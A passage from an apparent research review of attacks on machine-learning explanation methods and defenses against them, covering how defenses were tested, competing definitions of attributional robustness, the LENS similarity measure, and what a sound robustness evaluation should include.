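| Explanation method | TreeEnsemble sampling | Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja | Attacker who knew | The same three data sets |
| Explanation method | ManifoldShap | Taufiq and colleagues | Fixed wrapper | Wrapper and defender shared a classifier |
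| Explanation method | Rule of Thumb | Rawal and colleagues | Fixed wrapper | Decoys unrelated to the hidden feature |
| Explanation method | SHLIME | Chauhan and colleagues | Fixed wrapper | Wrappers built for LIME or SHAP alone |
| Training | Weight decay, softplus, Hessian penalty | Dombrowski and colleagues | Random noise | No search for the worst change |
| Training | SSR | Wang and colleagues | Fixed attack | 50 steps |
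| Training | Large learning rate | Mehrpanah and colleagues | Fixed attack | Ten steps |
| Training | RAR, ART, AAT, R2ET, ATEX | Their developers | Fixed attack | Settings not directly comparable |
| Training | Ordinary adversarial training | Hahnemann and colleagues | Attacker who knew | One small network and Grad-CAM only |
| Model repair | Replacing batch normalization | Kadir and colleagues | Attacker who knew, in part | Two simple attempts to avoid the defense |
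| Detector | CAD-Detect | Carmichael and Scheirer | Fixed wrapper | No wrapper designed to evade it |

Defenses that only change the training have had the easiest tests. An attack on a network trained this way uses the new weights, but its step size, length and goal may still be better suited to the undefended network. When Hahnemann and colleagues searched for the best attack settings for each network, RAR and ATEX did worse than in their developers' tests, although Hahnemann and colleagues also switched to Grad-CAM, which may explain part of the drop.

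Nearly all the informed attackers in the table were developers testing their own defenses, and they had little reason to keep trying after an attack failed. Outsiders have sometimes done better. For example, Ajalloeian and colleagues manipulated smoothed maps by combining additive changes with other kinds of changes.

Noppel also finds that some stages of the system have no dedicated defenses to test. He knows of no method for cleaning training data or filtering suspicious inputs that was developed specifically against attacks on explanations.

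### What "robust" means in different papers

Two defenses can pass a test of "attributional robustness" yet provide different protection, because their developers define the term differently. Noppel and Wressnegger arrange the definitions in a hierarchy, which Noppel's thesis develops further. Each definition specifies which pairs of inputs to compare and how similar their explanations must be. The comparison ignores overall scale, so doubling every score in an attribution map doesn't affect the result.

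There are three possible requirements. The explanations may have to be identical, to differ by at most a fixed amount ε, or to differ by at most $K$ times the distance between the inputs:

$$d\big(h(x),h(\tilde x)\big)\le K\,d(x,\tilde x)$$

The requirement may apply to all pairs of inputs, only to pairs that are close together, only to pairs with the same predicted class, or only to pairs that meet both conditions. This gives twelve definitions, and the table shows who uses them:

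| Pairs that count | Identical | Within ε | Within K times the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Too strict | Too strict | Wang and colleagues |
| Close together | Lee and colleagues | Levine and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| Same class | Too strict | | |
| Close together and same class | | Dombrowski and colleagues, Ivankay and colleagues | |

Limiting the difference between explanations to $K$ times the distance between their inputs also sets a fixed limit for nearby inputs. If $K$ is 2, explanations of inputs up to 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.2. But a fixed limit of 0.2 doesn't guarantee that $K$ is 2, because explanations can meet it and still differ by 0.2 for inputs only 0.001 apart, which would require a $K$ of at least 200.

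Some definitions that look different are equivalent. Suppose the limit with $K=2$ holds for all inputs up to 0.1 apart, and two inputs are 0.15 apart. The point halfway between them is 0.075 from each, so the explanation changes by at most 0.15 on each half of the path and 0.30 in total, which is twice the distance. The same argument works for longer distances with more intermediate points. It fails if the definition covers only inputs of the same class, because a point in between may belong to another class.

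The hierarchy ranks the twelve definitions by how much stability they require, but a stable explanation is not necessarily useful. For example, an explanation that is the same for every input satisfies all twelve.

A definition of robustness can also apply to a single input or to every input. Tests on a sample of images provide evidence only about those images. Noppel adds that even if each input has a radius within which explanations are robust, there may be no single radius that works for all inputs, a point he says earlier work overlooked.

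The right definition depends on what the attacker wants. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish three goals:

- **Changing the explanation and keeping the prediction.** A definition limited to inputs of the same class is enough.
- **Changing both.** That definition offers no protection here, because the two inputs now have different classes. The defender has to drop the class condition.
- **Changing the prediction and keeping the explanation.** Every definition in the hierarchy helps this attacker, who wants a map that stays the same while the diagnosis changes.

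A defender could counter the third attacker by requiring the map to change noticeably whenever the predicted class does. But this would help an attacker who wants to change both and does not care what the new map looks like. No single definition protects against all three, so anyone who claims that a defense is robust needs to say which attacker it is robust against.

Kiourti and colleagues' measure also requires similar class scores. They tested it on pairs of networks trained on the same data, one well and one badly. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last among the attribution methods for the good network (84% accuracy) and fourth for the bad one (57%). Their measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks, which they take as evidence that it measures the method and not the network.

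The order may partly reflect something simpler, the typical size of each method's scores, which could well be similar for both networks. Their formula compares the raw scores, so unless the maps are first brought to a common scale, a method whose scores are half as large gets half the measured change. The condition on the class score is also loose. In their example images it lets the score differ by 5, and if nothing else changes, a fall of 5 lowers a probability of 99.9% to 87%.

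### Whether a small shift counts as a failure

Suppose the three most important pixels of an image lie side by side, and an attack moves all three down by one row. The top-3 intersection falls to zero, as it would if they had moved to the opposite corner. A doctor looking at the map would hardly notice the one-row shift but could be misled by the move to the corner. Kamath and colleagues argue that top-k intersection and rank correlation therefore make attributions look more fragile than they are.

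Their alternative, LENS, also counts near misses. Let $S$ be the top $k$ pixels before the attack, $T$ the top $k$ pixels after it, and $N_w(S)$ all pixels within $w$ rows and columns of a pixel in $S$. The two versions of the measure are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|T\cap N_w(S)|}{k}$$

Precision is the share of old top pixels with a new one nearby, and recall is the share of new top pixels with an old one nearby. In the three-pixel example, both are 100% when $w=1$. When $w=0$, both equal ordinary top-k intersection. Before computing rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues replace each pixel's score with the average over its neighbourhood.

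Attacked explanations score much higher on LENS precision than on top-k intersection. For Integrated Gradients on images of handwritten digits and clothing, the top-100 intersection after attacks was about 40%, but LENS precision with $w=1$ was above 90%. On one flower photograph, the top-1000 intersection was 14%, while LENS precision was 37% with $w=1$ and 62% with $w=2$.

Part of this rise is automatic, because a larger neighbourhood also matches more pixels by chance. If the top 100 pixels of a 28-by-28 image were scattered at random, two unrelated maps would have an intersection of about 13% and a LENS score of about 68% with $w=1$. An intersection of 40% is 31% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and a LENS score of 90% is 68% of the way. Real top pixels cluster, so this is only a rough correction, but it suggests that many of the digits' top pixels had moved only a little.

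The measure can reverse the verdict on a defense. Kamath and colleagues applied random changes to ImageNet images and compared a ResNet-50 with standard training to one with ordinary adversarial training. These are the results for $k=1000$ and $w=3$:

| Attribution | Top-k: standard → adversarial | LENS recall: standard → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.79 → 0.72 |
| Gradient × image | 0.33 → 0.17 | 0.78 → 0.73 |
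| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 → 0.19 | 0.71 → 0.73 |
| GradSHAP | 0.23 → 0.17 | 0.65 → 0.73 |
| LRP | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.25 → 0.41 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 → 0.56 | 0.76 → 0.97 |

Adversarial training made four of the six attributions less stable when measured by top-k intersection, but four of the six more stable when measured by LENS. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the advantage they saw from adversarial training on smaller data sets disappears on larger ones. The table's results come from random changes to the input, so they do not contradict Wang and colleagues, who found adversarially trained ImageNet networks considerably robust to optimised attacks.

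Kamath and colleagues also propose changing the attribution itself to spread out its top pixels. They take the highest-scored pixel, exclude its neighbours, take the highest-scored of the rest, and repeat until they have $k$ pixels. With this step, the LENS recall of LRP on the standard network rose from 0.25 to 0.75. The higher figure is hard to interpret because two unrelated maps could score nearly as well. On a 224-by-224 image, the neighbourhoods of 1,000 randomly scattered pixels cover about 62% of the picture when $w=3$, and they generally cover more if the pixels have to be spaced apart.

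A survey offers some support for LENS, but less than its 70% agreement rate suggests. Participants saw the maps of a flower before and after a change, without knowing which was which. Their answers counted as agreeing with LENS if they found the maps the same, found them different but both related to the image, or preferred the altered map. Only a preference for the original counted as agreeing with top-k intersection. Someone who saw a clear difference and picked a map at random would therefore have counted in favour of LENS half the time.

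LENS has not had an adaptive test either. When Kamath and colleagues redesigned a standard attack to lower the LENS score, it did less damage than the original attack, even as measured by LENS. The redesigned attack therefore did not find the worst case, and the high LENS scores are only upper limits on robustness. Kamath and colleagues conclude that such attacks may need fundamentally different ideas.

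LENS suits data where neighbouring features mean nearly the same thing, such as the pixels in a photograph. In a credit file, income may be next to missed payments, and shifting attribution from one column to the other changes the explanation completely. For images, reporting both measures, along with the value each would have for unrelated maps, would show how much of a change is local.

### What a sound test includes

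A sound test starts by stating the threat. For input manipulation, this means stating how much the attacker may change the input, what the attacker knows, which of the three goals the attacker has, and what kind of new map the attacker wants. The new map can be a fixed target, any map far from the original, or one derived from the original, such as its inverse. An attack with a fixed target may fail even without a defense because the target is impossible to reach. Using the real map of another image as the target reduces this risk.

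When the attacker is a dishonest model owner, the threat model should specify how closely the manipulated model must match the honest one. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish similar accuracy from agreement on individual cases. Two binary classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of cases, so an owner who only has to match the accuracy has much more freedom to change the model.

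The tester then retunes the attack for each defended model and runs it until it stops improving. If the defense contains a step that blocks gradients, the attack should use a smooth substitute for that step, and if the defense is random, the attack should average over the randomness. The tester must put the same effort into attacking the undefended model, or the comparison means little. The tester should also try several attack goals, since a network that resists one may fail against another.

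An evaluation should report accuracy on clean inputs alongside every robustness figure, and accuracy under attack if the user also relies on the prediction. It should also report how much the defense changes the explanations of clean inputs, which can reveal whether the defense exploits the constant-attribution loophole.

The last element is faithfulness to the model that makes the decisions. The test for it should suit the explanation's purpose and should not use the same noise as the defense. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, such as its baseline. Without these details, another team cannot tell whether a different result comes from a better attack or from a different attribution.
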